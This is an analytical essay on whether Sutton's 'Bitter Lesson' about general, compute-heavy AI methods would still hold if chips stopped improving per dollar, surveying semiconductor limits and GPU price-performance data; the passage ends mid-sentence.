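# Whether general learning methods would keep winning if computing stopped getting cheaper

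## Sutton's argument and its assumption that computing gets cheaper

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, Sutton (2019) argued that the lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use a lot of computation end up well ahead of methods that rely on what people know about the task. He attributed this to computation getting exponentially cheaper, which lets methods that can use more of it improve along with the hardware.

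Chips may eventually stop improving per dollar. Whether Sutton's lesson would still hold then depends on what role the falling price of computing plays in his argument, and his short essay is fairly vague about that.

### Compute, training and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Researchers usually count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly until the network's outputs fit the data or earn more reward. Running the trained model also uses compute. Each answer takes far less than training did, but a popular model gives a great many answers.

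Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, after adjusting for inflation. If one ignores idle time, the compute in a training run is then

compute = spending on hardware × price-performance × running time.

A developer who wants ten times the compute can wait for chips that are ten times better per dollar. The developer can also just spend ten times as much, or run the same machines ten times longer. (Operations per second are a simplification. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also counts memory capacity and the speed of the connections between parts, since improving one of these alone does not make the whole system faster.)

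A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's error and the compute, data or parameters used to produce it. It is usually a power law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11%, and halving the error takes roughly a million times the compute. Steady progress along such a curve therefore requires compute to multiply year after year.

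Forecasters rely heavily on these curves. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the scaling measurements of Kaplan and colleagues and Sutton's essay as grounds for predicting AI from compute. The research organisation Epoch AI writes in *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance.

### The argument in numbered premises

Laid out in order, Sutton's reasoning goes like this:

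1. Building human knowledge of a task into a system helps at first.
2. The gains from built-in knowledge level off, and the knowledge eventually gets in the way of further progress.
3. The compute available to AI systems keeps growing, and grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.
4. Search (trying out many possible moves or solutions and keeping the best) and learning can turn that extra compute into better performance, apparently without limit.

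It follows that search and learning outperform built-in knowledge in the long run, even if they start out behind. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton gives several reasons for the levelling off. Hand-built knowledge complicates a system, which makes it harder for the system to use more compute. Researchers have limited time, and hours spent on one approach can't be spent on the other. They also grow attached to their approach. None of these reasons depends on the price of chips, so the second premise could hold even if hardware stopped improving.

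Near the end of his essay, Sutton numbers four observations, and the growth of compute is not among them. He presents it in the opening paragraph as the "ultimate reason" for the pattern, so the essay's explanation is separate from its historical record. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, on which scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, on which approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches based on computation. A halt in chip improvement would not affect the soft reading, which is about the past, but it could affect the explanation and with it any reason to expect the pattern to continue.

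The premise about search and learning also has a weakness. Sutton gave a stricter version of it in a talk in Toronto in October 2016. According to the notes in Synced's *Richard Sutton* (2017), he called a method scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the compute it gets. Under a power law with an exponent like the one above, performance grows much more slowly than compute. General methods keep improving, but only with enormous growth in compute, so they are more exposed to a slowdown than the word "proportional" suggests.

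### What Sutton concedes about constant compute

Sutton complains that most AI researchers have worked as if their systems would always have the same amount of compute. He grants, in brackets, that if this were so, drawing on human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". He rejects the assumption because massively more computation "inevitably" arrives. But by his own reasoning, the researchers he criticises would have been behaving fairly sensibly if compute had stayed fixed.

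Sutton's claim is narrower than it may seem. It concerns how to improve a system, not which system is ahead, so a general method that already beats its hand-built rivals would still beat them right after compute stopped growing. He also calls using human knowledge "one of the only ways" to improve, which leaves room for others, most obviously a better general algorithm that gets more out of the same compute. And he is supposing that the compute "available to the agent", meaning what one system has to work with, is constant, which is different from supposing that its price is constant.

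CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a forecast that looks much like Sutton's conditional. It expected growth in compute to slow, and thought researchers would then probably turn from "brute-force" methods to approaches focused on specific applications. It also expected more efficient hardware and algorithms to help, though probably not enough to fully offset the slowdown. This forecast is about what researchers would choose to work on, so they could all move to specialised systems as predicted and still find, some years later, that a general one did better.

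### Three readings of the cause

Sutton attributes the success of general methods to "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation", which he presents as a generalisation of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Taken literally, this is a claim about price. The abstract of his 2016 talk, which Synced reprinted, similarly describes the longest trend in AI as one towards cheaper computation, and *thus* towards search and learning. On this reading, a stall (a lasting period in which price-performance improves little or not at all) removes the cause outright. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have the same compute next year as this year, and its general methods would lose the gains that each new generation of chips used to bring.

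But within two sentences Sutton moves from the cost of computation to the amount available, and his argument depends on the amount. A learning algorithm does better with more operations, whoever pays for them. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) start with quantity, writing that Moore's law brings "steady exponential increases in computer power" and that researchers should favour methods that scale with that power. If quantity is what matters, a stall in price-performance does not by itself undermine the argument, because compute per training run can still grow as fast as spending does, or as fast as developers are willing to lengthen their runs.

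The compute used in AI was already growing faster than the compute a dollar buys before Sutton's essay became famous. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays Ryan Carey's observation that the compute used in the largest AI projects of the 2010s was doubling every 3.5 months, while the compute a dollar buys was growing about 4 to 12 times more slowly. Most of the growth came from firms spending more. Because budgets are limited, spending can't sustain exponential growth indefinitely. If computing stopped getting cheaper, Sutton's argument, read as a claim about the quantity of compute, could still hold for the first year but may fail later.

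Sutton's essay can also be read as saying that the price of compute matters only relative to the price of skilled people. He calls the effort that went into hand-built speech systems "a colossal waste of researcher's time", and the whole essay can be taken as advice about where to spend expensive hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point to him in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, saying that tuning by researchers can work but scales much worse than compute, which is growing exponentially. Sutton answered "Yep". Neither mentioned wages, so this reading is partly a reconstruction.

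Sutton's argument would be weaker, though not entirely defeated, if the price of an operation stopped falling. Compute would then get cheaper relative to expert labour only as fast as experts' pay rose. If real pay grew by 2% a year, the ratio of compute prices to pay would take about 35 years to halve, compared with about two years at the pace of Moore's law.

The ratio could also move the other way. Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once AI systems could do research themselves, so that the supply of researchers grew as fast as compute. Sutton doubted it, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from its own play. His example is a good answer for Go, but it doesn't settle whether cheap expertise would be worth buying when extra compute is unavailable.

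Sutton wrote that computing gets cheaper, but his argument depends only on more computing becoming available. The version of the assumption that concerns researchers' labour best explains why this should matter to someone planning a research project.

### Scarcity is not the same as a stall

A stall is a low rate of improvement in computing, whereas scarcity is a low level of compute. AI researchers in the 1970s had little compute by later standards, but they weren't in a stall because better machines kept coming. If chips stagnated, a laboratory with a giant data centre would face a stall while still having plenty of compute.

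The difference matters because a general method outperforms a given hand-built one only above a certain amount of compute, the crossover point. If the available compute is already above that point, a stall leaves the general method ahead, though it improves more slowly from then on, as may everything else. If the available compute is below it, the hand-built system keeps a lead that it would have lost had computing kept getting cheaper. Suppose a general method needs a thousand times more compute than anyone can currently give it, which is about ten doublings. If compute doubles every two years, the wait is twenty years, which a young researcher might reasonably plan around. If it doubles every twenty years, the wait is two centuries, too long for anyone to follow Sutton's advice to bet on the long run.

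Better learning algorithms also lower the crossover point, while better hand-built systems raise it, and both kinds of work can continue when chips do not improve. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the better approach for a given task could therefore still change, but the one trend that was moving every task, sooner or later, toward general methods would be gone.

Sutton and colleagues come close to this distinction when they write that computer power, though ever more plentiful, "is never infinite", and that using it efficiently matters more the more of it there is. Their point is about the level of compute, so it gives a reason to care about efficiency even while compute is growing quickly, but no guidance on what to do if that growth stops.

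### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, on 19 March 2019. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) gives six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, and the fifth concerns hardware. Moore's law is slowing, he wrote, to the point where some computer architects report that the doubling time for computation on a single chip is moving from one year to twenty. He added that Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, broke down around 2006, so machines now draw more power as they perform better. His example was the self-driving car, which needs about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

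The slowdown in Moore's law weakens Sutton's argument under the price reading, unless chips get cheaper to make. It has little effect on the argument under the quantity reading, because a firm can buy more chips even if they have stopped improving. The twenty-year figure also warrants some caution, because Brooks does not say which architects reported it and because it describes a single chip, while Sutton's claim is about cost.

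Brooks's comparison of watts is about scarce power. A small robot can carry only so much battery, which limits its onboard compute however cheap chips become. Data centres have no such limit, though their operators must pay for electricity. Brooks's point about small robots is sound, but it does not follow that large-scale training must reach the same limit.

Brooks's objection about convolution may matter more than his objection about Moore's law if computing stops getting cheaper. Image-recognition networks of the time began with convolution, a human-designed structure that let them recognise an object wherever it appeared in the frame. Brooks argued that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computing. Sutton could reply that his essay explicitly allows for convolution, and that computing gets cheaper anyway. Without falling prices, the second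 part of that reply would no longer hold, and built-in structure that saves computing would become more valuable.

The other objection, from Brooks, is that learning systems had only moved human labour elsewhere, into labelling data and designing networks, and that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. If he is right, the labour reading overstated the savings even while chips were improving on schedule.

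### What Sutton has said since

Sutton has continued to assume that computing will get cheaper. In a 2022 talk, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), he said that the cost of computing was still dropping exponentially. He put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, and expected that chance to rise with each later year as computing got cheaper. This forecast would have to change if computing stopped getting cheaper.

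Sutton has been more relaxed about the lesson itself. When Patel asked whether it would still hold after machines reach human-level intelligence, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not apply to the next seventy years. Patel was not asking about the price of computing, but if Sutton sees the lesson as a fact about one period, he can hardly insist that it would hold after the conditions of that period end. He sounded firmer in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him saying that, in the long run, building in knowledge "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".

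Sutton's newest project depends directly on cheaper computing. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI agent with a trillion parameters that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed conceded that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton responded by citing Moore's law. Doubling every 18 months gives a factor of a hundred in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in the mid-2030s.

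The arithmetic is right for ten years (five would bring only a factor of ten), but it applies Moore's law to energy use, where Brooks had said the old trend was already broken. If that trend stalled, better algorithms would have to supply the whole factor of a hundred. Sutton is looking for such algorithms. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. He means new ways of learning that have no expert knowledge of any particular task built in.

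## What could stop chips from improving per dollar

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Manufacturers print them onto round silicon wafers using patterns of light, then cut each wafer into chips. Brooks argues in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore's law worked for so long because a digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no, and a smaller switch does that just as well until there is almost nothing left to halve. The gains from greater precision were also unusually large. After 25 doublings of the number of components, the equipment has to be about 5,800 times more precise, but the chip holds 33 million times more components.

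Besides the number of transistors, though, price-performance depends on what each one costs, how fast it switches, how many can switch at once without overheating the chip, and whether data reaches them in time. A limit on one of these doesn't necessarily stop price-performance from improving. Chipmakers ran into the first serious limit about twenty years ago.

### Power and the end of Dennard scaling

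A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance. Its switching power is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where frequency is how often it switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed how to shrink transistors without raising the power per unit of chip area. Suppose a new generation multiplies every dimension, and the voltage, by 0.7. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and voltage squared to 0.49, while frequency can rise by about 1.4 because smaller transistors switch faster. Each transistor then uses about half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs them 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

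*Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) puts the actual voltage reduction at about 15% per generation instead of the planned 30%. With the smaller cut, power per transistor falls only to 0.72 of its previous value while the area still halves, so heat per unit area rises by almost half in one generation and nearly fivefold in four. By the mid-2000s, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), power had become the limit for all computing systems, including high-end servers.

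The main obstacle to lower voltages is leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and the supply voltage has to exceed that threshold by a safe margin, so lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the threshold too. But a transistor never turns off completely, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases the leakage current by up to ten times. The threshold also depends on the thickness of the insulating layer at the gate. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes this layer as already down to a practical limit of several atoms. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) notes that leakage typically consumes more power than switching does in transistors smaller than about 45 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre).

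The same formula explains why clock speeds flattened. If the voltage falls by 15% and the frequency stays the same, heat per unit area rises by only about 3% per generation. Chipmakers took roughly this approach, and one cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Designers instead put several slower processors on each chip, which saves energy if the work can be split efficiently among them. Neural networks suit this design because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is easy to split up, so AI lost less from the change than most software did.

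If the voltage stops falling altogether, heat per unit area rises by about 1.4 times per generation even at a fixed clock speed. To hold it constant, designers have to limit the share of transistors that switch at any moment to about 70% after one generation and 17% after five. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". The 17% is a worst case, because newer transistors, whose gates wrap around the current's path on three or four sides, leak less and need less voltage. Designers also fill dark silicon with specialised circuits that run only for certain tasks. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) links this trend to the end of Dennard scaling.

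The end of Dennard scaling limits gains in speed and energy efficiency, but it doesn't stop transistors from getting smaller or cheaper to make, so it wouldn't by itself stop chips from improving per dollar. It still raises the cost of an operation indirectly, because the owner pays for more electricity and cooling, and for transistors that can't all run at once.

### Lithography: wavelength, tools and dates

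Lithography is the printing step. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive film, the resist, which covers the wafer. The finest lines it can print in one exposure follow a simple rule:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25.

The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, down from 193 nm in the previous generation. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives a resolution of 13 nm for today's EUV machines, which have an NA of 0.33, and 8 nm for the new "High-NA" machines, which have an NA of 0.55. By the same rule, a proposed "hyper-NA" machine at 0.75 would reach about 6 nm. The "2-nanometre"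 in a chip's name is a marketing label and doesn't describe the spacing of its features. In that generation, neighbouring gates are about 48 nm apart, centre to centre, and the closest wires about 22 nm.

A manufacturer can also print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern each time. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the semiconductor industry's planning document, called combining this with EUV lithography "a question of cost, not feasibility" (IRDS, 2020). Limits on lithography therefore tend to stop chips from getting cheaper before they stop them from getting denser.

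A more expensive machine can still make chips cheaper. According to New Electronics, IRDS chairman Paolo Gargini told a meeting that one EUV exposure replaces four of the older kind at about half the cost, even counting the more expensive machine. But that saving shrinks if EUV layers also need several exposures, which IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) describes as likely.

At these sizes, chance differences in where photons land can also leave lines rough or broken. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons and the random variation matters more. A higher dose reduces this problem but slows production unless the light source gets brighter. IRDS projected that the dose would have to triple over four generations, and by 2023 the projection was on track.

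The size of the resist's molecules also limits how precisely lines can be printed. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) reports a spacing of 1.8 nm between the molecules in one tin-based resist, more than a fifth of the width of the 8 nm target line. Smaller molecules would need even more light. ASML plans a one-kilowatt light source, which would draw 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts of electricity per machine, though free-electron lasers might do the job with less than 0.3 megawatts.

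The tools and factories have also become much more expensive. Appuals' *Google Data Indicates Transistor Costs Are Expected to Increase* puts High-NA machines at $300–400 million each. About fifty years after Moore's original paper, Brooks put the cost of a chip factory at about $7 billion, while Abachy reports $20–30 billion for a leading-edge one. A company can bear these costs if it can spread them over enough chips. The High-NA machines also expose only half the usual area at a time, which complicates making large chips.

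In 2023 the magazine Asterisk reported Gargini's prediction that lithography would reach its limits around 2029. The current roadmap from imec, a Belgian research organisation that works with the main chipmakers, extends well past that date. The table gives the roadmap's dates and dimensions, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The "A" in the node names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. A cell is a standard block of logic, and the last column is based on cell height multiplied by gate spacing, a common stand-in for area.

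| Generation | Expected date | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

If everything goes to plan, density will rise by a factor of 3.2 in about twelve years, doubling roughly every seven years instead of every two. The gate spacing does not shrink between A10 and A5. Older imec slides by Samavedam showed it falling to between 36 and 40 nm from A7 onwards, so part of the shrinking has already been delayed.

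The dates may also slip. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes a second imec roadmap, under which development should finish in 2034 for A7 and 2040 for A3, with production coming later.

### Why denser chips may not be cheaper

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. When a new generation doubled the density, a wafer could cost 40% more and each transistor would still be 30% cheaper. Density gains are now smaller. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, advertises its 2 nm process as just over 1.15 times as dense as its 3 nm process, with 15% more speed or 30% less power. If a 2 nm wafer cost 30% more, each transistor on it would cost about 13% more.

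Some analysts think transistors stopped getting cheaper with the 28 nm generation, around 2011. Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, made this claim in 2014. EEJournal (2015) reported that another analyst, Linley, also expected the cost per transistor to rise between the 28 nm and 20 nm generations. Asterisk cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) in which the cost rises after 2011 and returns to its level of around 2005 by the 3 nm generation.

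The evidence for rising costs is thinner than the number of articles about it suggests. In a keynote reported by Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that the graphs showing rising costs all came from a single IBS report, which used a model. Intel said its costs were on track, but it kept its wafer costs secret, so nobody outside could check. In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar, 2016), MonolithIC 3D announced that its prediction had come true and offered another IBS table as confirmation. The company develops 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, so it had a commercial interest in the claim.

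Better support came in 2023, when Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that the cost per transistor had stayed flat in each generation since 28 nm. Or-Bach presented this as vindication. Google designs its own AI chips, so it has good reason to know manufacturing costs. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim but reports that, on Google's figures, transistors at 5 and 3 nm are slightly more expensive than at 28 nm. A cost model published by SemiWiki shows the cost of logic transistors rising at 2 nm because the shrink is so modest, but the same analysis projects a larger shrink in the generation after that.

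*Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017), however, reports that engineers working on the IRDS, the industry's own roadmap, thought shrinking had been cutting the cost of chips all along and would continue to do so until about 2024. Costs at 28 nm may therefore have flattened for some manufacturers but not for others. Estimates for 2 nm agree more closely, though the companies that know the actual costs still don't publish them.

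Of these limits, flat transistor costs come closest to a stall because they directly concern price, but performance per dollar can still improve. Faster transistors do more work for the same money. Designers can also get more operations out of the same number of transistors, for example by using less precise numbers or circuits that do only matrix multiplication. In one example from Asterisk, Google's third-generation AI chip performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, although it was made with an older process (16 nm rather than 12 nm).

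Gains from design must eventually run out as well, because a circuit can only be simplified so far, but they can be large until then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are pessimistic about hardware and see no real successor to the transistor. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, mostly through chip design. Even that upper limit would mean a doubling every 2.3 years, close to the traditional pace of Moore's law.

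### Memory falls behind arithmetic

An AI chip keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory chips, called DRAM, and fetches them as needed. Bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second. If a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second but fetch only 4 trillion bytes, it has to do 250 operations with each byte it fetches to run at full speed.

This is a fairly small problem for training, because training applies each parameter to many examples at once. A model writing one answer for one user does only about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it fetches, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Serving many users together uses more of that capacity, because they share each fetch.

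Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than processor speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. According to Asterisk, peak DRAM bandwidth grew 30-fold in twenty years, or about 19% a year, while the arithmetic speed of processors grew 90,000-fold, or about 77% a year. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* claims only that memory has trailed compute by a factor of two or more.

Bandwidth between the chips is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each one. The connections are far larger than transistors and have shrunk much more slowly, and running them faster can't make up the difference because clock rates have flattened. The transistors that drive the connections are also large, and in SemiWiki's cost model they are the most expensive kind on the chip, even on a cheap 16 nm wafer.

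The cost per bit has a different explanation, which is that a DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge and has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. According to Brooks, Moore warned in his 1965 paper that his trend would not apply to storing energy, because a given amount of energy takes up a certain number of atoms. A DRAM cell therefore can't shrink as freely as a switch. Designers can put more memory on the processor, in a faster form called SRAM, but SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking too. Mujtaba's summary of the imec roadmap describes their area as stable by the 3 nm generation.

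High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around part of the problem by stacking DRAM chips and giving each stack many more connections to the processor. But in 2023 Asterisk put the price of the most advanced HBM at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM. Stacks also trap heat. Hot memory loses its charge sooner, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat.

Memory limits how fast chips can run and how cheap they can get. It could cause a stall that operations per dollar, the usual measure, would miss if that figure kept rising on paper but memory could not supply data fast enough for chips to perform those operations. Forecasts of a memory limit have a poor record so far, though. Asterisk calculated in 2023 that if ordinary DRAM bandwidth were the limiting factor, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and GPT-5 might arrive in 2040. OpenAI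 released GPT-5 in August 2025. A product's name is a poor measure of compute, but the calculation left out too many ways around the limit, as Asterisk partly acknowledged. For example, FlashAttention tripled the training speed of GPT-2 by reordering the model's calculations so that they access memory less often.

### Stacking, packaging and new materials

If transistors can't get much smaller, manufacturers can stack them. The nearest version is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits need two types of transistor, which normally sit side by side, and a CFET places one above the other. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, and Mujtaba gives a density gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times. The evidence for higher density is good, but it comes from laboratories, and imec does not expect CFETs in production before about 2033. The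 A5 and A3 cells in the imec roadmap rely on CFETs, so the seven-year doubling already includes their gain.

It is much less clear whether stacking makes logic cheaper. It does work for flash memory, the kind that stores files. According to SemiAnalysis, flash makers lay down many alternating layers and run vertical channels through them, forming a memory cell wherever a channel crosses a layer. Adding layers adds cells without finer lithography, so each bit gets cheaper.

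Logic is more complicated, and each new tier needs its own precise EUV exposures. Every exposure can introduce defects, and one bad tier can ruin the whole stack. The IRDS estimated that defects per exposure would have to fall about tenfold with each generation to keep enough chips working, but they had been falling by 20% or less. Stacking also brings back the heat problem, because it puts more transistors over the same area without making each one use less power.

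Packaging looks more promising for price, at least in the short run. A company can make several small chips ("chiplets") and join them in one package instead of making one large chip. Suppose a wafer has one random defect for every ten square centimetres. About 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips would then have no defects, compared with 82% of chips a quarter of that size, so much less silicon goes to waste. The company can also make only the logic on the newest process and use older, cheaper processes for the rest. Chipmakers already do this on a large scale. However, joining the pieces costs money, and a company can repeat the saving from splitting up a chip only so many times.

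Packaging can also bring memory closer to the processor. Intel is working on bonding DRAM directly onto logic. Imec's roadmap includes memory built into the interposer, the layer that connects the chips in a package. Imec projects that this memory's bandwidth will rise 200-fold between the A14 generation and A2, which it expects around 2041. That would greatly ease the memory wall, but nobody has built it yet.

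Plans of this kind can be far too optimistic. In 2023 Asterisk predicted that stacking and packaging would raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. Imec's roadmap now shows logic cell density rising by about half by then, so nearly all of the remaining gain would have to come from stacking whole chips.

New materials are the most distant route to better chips. In today's most advanced transistors, current flows through thin sheets of silicon, and Intel found that electrons start to scatter off the rough surfaces once a sheet is thinner than about 3 nm. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM*, quotes the company calling this a practical limit. Materials only a few atoms thick could allow gates shorter than 10 nm.

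Intel has built prototypes of both types of transistor from such materials, including one type on a full-size 300 mm wafer, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes*. This is an important step towards manufacturing, but the technology is very far from putting billions of these transistors on every chip at a competitive price. Imec's two roadmaps put the transistors' first use in 2041 and 2043.

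## Whether the improvement per dollar has already slowed

If these limits already mattered for AI, each new generation of chips would give buyers less extra computing for their money than the one before. Whether that has happened depends a lot on the measure used. The traditional one is operations per second per dollar, using numbers 32 bits long. AI chips now mostly use shorter numbers, so some analysts adjust for length. Other measures are the cost of renting a chip for an hour and the cost of a useful task, such as answering a user's request. Judging by rental prices, computing seemed to be getting more expensive in 2026, even though the chips were still getting better.

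### The trend up to 2021

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that also suit neural networks. In an earlier study, Epoch AI compared the prices and specifications of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories buying better chips, and it considered 2.5 years the more reliable figure. Performance per dollar on 16-bit numbers grew at about the same rate.

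So performance per dollar kept improving up to 2021, though somewhat more slowly than Moore's law. The 32-bit measure has become less useful since then. Our World in Data still uses it in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), but warns that modern training typically relies on shorter numbers, which chips process faster. If a designer replaces some of a chip's 32-bit circuits with 8-bit ones, the chip becomes better for AI but scores worse on this measure. A flat line on it would therefore be poor evidence that improvement had stalled.

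### Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025

In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that can do either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score for both. Epoch then calculates, for all the chips sold in a quarter,

performance per dollar = sum of (score × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold).

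The analysis gives more weight to chips that buyers spend more on. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia (the largest maker of AI chips), AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and adjusts spending for inflation.

Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is 49% a year (90% interval: 36 to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. That looks like an acceleration from the earlier doubling time of 2.5 years, but three years is a short period, and most of the gain came in one jump. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling per year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

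In Epoch's table, Nvidia's A100, from 2020, gives 0.63 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, gives about 2.3 times as much. That is a 3.7-fold gain in roughly five years, or a doubling every 2.6 years, which is almost exactly the old trend. By the end of 2025, progress per dollar had not slowed, but it probably had not sped up much either. The H100, which came between the two, gave only about 27% more performance per dollar at its 2023 price than the A100, so progress could easily have seemed to be stalling in early 2024.

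The average also depends on which chips people buy. The H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in late 2024 and almost none a year later, which makes the rise in the average look slightly larger. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore improve performance per dollar for a while by reducing that margin, without any progress in chip design.

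### Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked in 2018

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is much more pessimistic. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since gained only from features that designers can add once. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step), high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

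Dettmers thinks the list ends there, and he has some authority on this point because he has studied which number formats work best for running models. He argues that any further change would trade memory use against speed. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and infers that scaling has only a year or two left.

Epoch's measure is a fairly good test of the claim about hardware. Shorter numbers and faster memory don't by themselves raise a chip's score. Tensor cores do, but Nvidia introduced them in 2017, before Dettmers's peak, so both the A100 and the GB300 have them. The 3.7-fold gain between those two chips must therefore come largely from something else, and Dettmers's claim, taken literally, is wrong.

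Epoch also gives a more striking figure, a 37-fold gain per dollar from Nvidia's 2016 P100 to the GB300, but this is weaker evidence against Dettmers because the P100 had no tensor cores.

Epoch's adjustment for shorter numbers is imperfect because the work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. A chip that halves the length can therefore sometimes do more than twice as many operations, which raises its score. This may explain some of the GB300's lead over the GB200, a slightly earlier Blackwell chip. The gain from the A100 to the GB200 is 2.8-fold.

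### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown that partly supports Dettmers. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), he puts the improvement in a single Nvidia chip at about 5,000-fold in twelve years, measured on running trained models. The factors are

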